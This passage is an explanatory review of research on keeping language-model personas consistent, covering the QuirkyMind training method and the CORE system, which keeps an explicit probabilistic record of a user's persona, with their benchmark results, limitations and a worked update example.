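The QuirkyMind method trains a compact representation of the persona alongside the ordinary text. One stage of training moves this representation towards the person's actual answer and away from the alternatives. Another teaches the model to express the representation in words. The paper's accuracy figures for Llama are inconsistent, so the table shows only the other two models.

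| Model and prompt | Expected views | Unusual views |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, plain prompt | 29.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, QuirkyMind | 39.8% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 8B, plain prompt | 28.5% | 26.8% |
| Mistral 8B, QuirkyMind | 40.6% | 38.2% |

QuirkyMind helped with both kinds of persona, but the gap between them grew slightly, though it was much smaller than the worked example suggests. This may be because the test measures prediction more than persistence. The descriptions give little beyond a person's politics and income, and the model has to guess the rest from a few other answers. Nobody could reliably infer an unusual opinion from that. A better test would state the opinion at the start and check whether the persona still expresses it after fifty turns of conversation.

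Chu and colleagues also measured caricature, using PersonaChat, a dataset of mostly conventional characters. Standard fine-tuning got 99.9% of multiple-choice answers right, but the variety of word pairs in the model's writing fell from 0.38 without a persona to 0.28. QuirkyMind got 97.6% right and raised variety to 0.52, but it exaggerated stereotypes more, scoring 0.86 against 0.73 for standard fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues describe QuirkyMind as avoiding stereotypical collapse, which is hard to reconcile with that score.

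Enforcing consistency can also remove contradictions that are part of a persona. In about one in eight of roughly 400 errors, the model simplified a persona with conflicting views, such as a social liberal who supports military spending, into someone more predictable. Chu and colleagues suspect their training objective contributes by penalising contradiction too heavily.

### Keeping an explicit record

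Each time a model replies, it usually has to infer the persona again from the whole conversation. In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system called CORE that keeps a record of the persona instead. CORE tracks the user's persona, not the model's, but the problem is similar. It is meant to stop a few passing remarks from outweighing what users have said about themselves.

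For each attribute, such as diet, CORE stores a probability for every possible value, including "unknown". When a message arrives, it gives each value v a score Δ(v) for how strongly the message supports it. It also estimates whether the message is relevant, whether it is ambiguous and whether it conflicts with the record. It then chooses to commit the evidence to the record, defer it or ignore it. If it commits, the update is

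new probability of v ∝ old probability of v × exp(g × Δ(v))

where g is between 0 and 1. With g = 1 this is Bayes' rule, if Δ is the log-likelihood. A smaller g shrinks the update, and deferring or ignoring the message sets g to 0.

Suppose the record gives a user a 90% chance of being vegetarian and 10% of eating meat. The user asks how to cook a steak, which favours "eats meat" by 2 in log-odds. With g = 1, this request lowers the probability of "vegetarian" to 55%, and a second one like it lowers it to 14%. But the steak might be for a visiting parent, so CORE could defer the evidence and leave the probability at 90%. If the user then says they have started eating meat again, and this favours "eats meat" by 4, an update with g = 0.8 lowers the probability from 90% to 27%.

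Zhang and colleagues trained CORE on Llama 3.2 3B, first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning. On ALOE, a test of whether replies fit preferences revealed over a conversation, it scored 82.9, against 75.8 for the best competing method on the same model. They also built a harder test, PERSIST, which establishes a user's preferences and then puts them under pressure with ambiguous remarks, appeals to authority and false urgency. CORE scored 80.8 for recalling the original preferences, against 71.9 for that competitor. The share of probability that drifted away from the established values fell from 12.6% to 10.1%.

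The decision to commit or defer seems to matter. Without it, CORE's ALOE score fell to 78.8, and the share of unsupported changes written to the record rose from 11.3% to 22.9%. But a version that learned to name these decisions without using them to revise a record scored 80.0, so more than half of CORE's lead over the competitor may come from its extra training labels.

CORE adds only 23 milliseconds per turn, so its main drawback is slower adaptation. It recorded clear and lasting changes of preference immediately but deferred tentative ones until the user confirmed them. It doesn't store deferred evidence separately, so several weak hints change the record only if CORE re-evaluates them together when a later message arrives. An ideal Bayesian would update on each hint as it arrived. With CORE, a user who gradually loses interest in running without saying so might keep getting marathon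 advice for some time, a risk Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

A record also depends on the quality of its first entries. When the pressure came before the user had stated any preference, CORE wrongly committed 20.9% of the conflicting evidence to the record, compared with 11.6% when a preference was already there. The record is also limited to a list of attributes chosen in advance, which covered 87–91% of the attributes in the three test sets.

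The record for an assigned persona could be stricter, since a user's messages needn't change the entry for who is speaking, but they would still have to be able to change other entries. An examiner assigned to be stern should still be the examiner after an hour of friendly conversation, but should stop the exam if the candidate says they feel faint.
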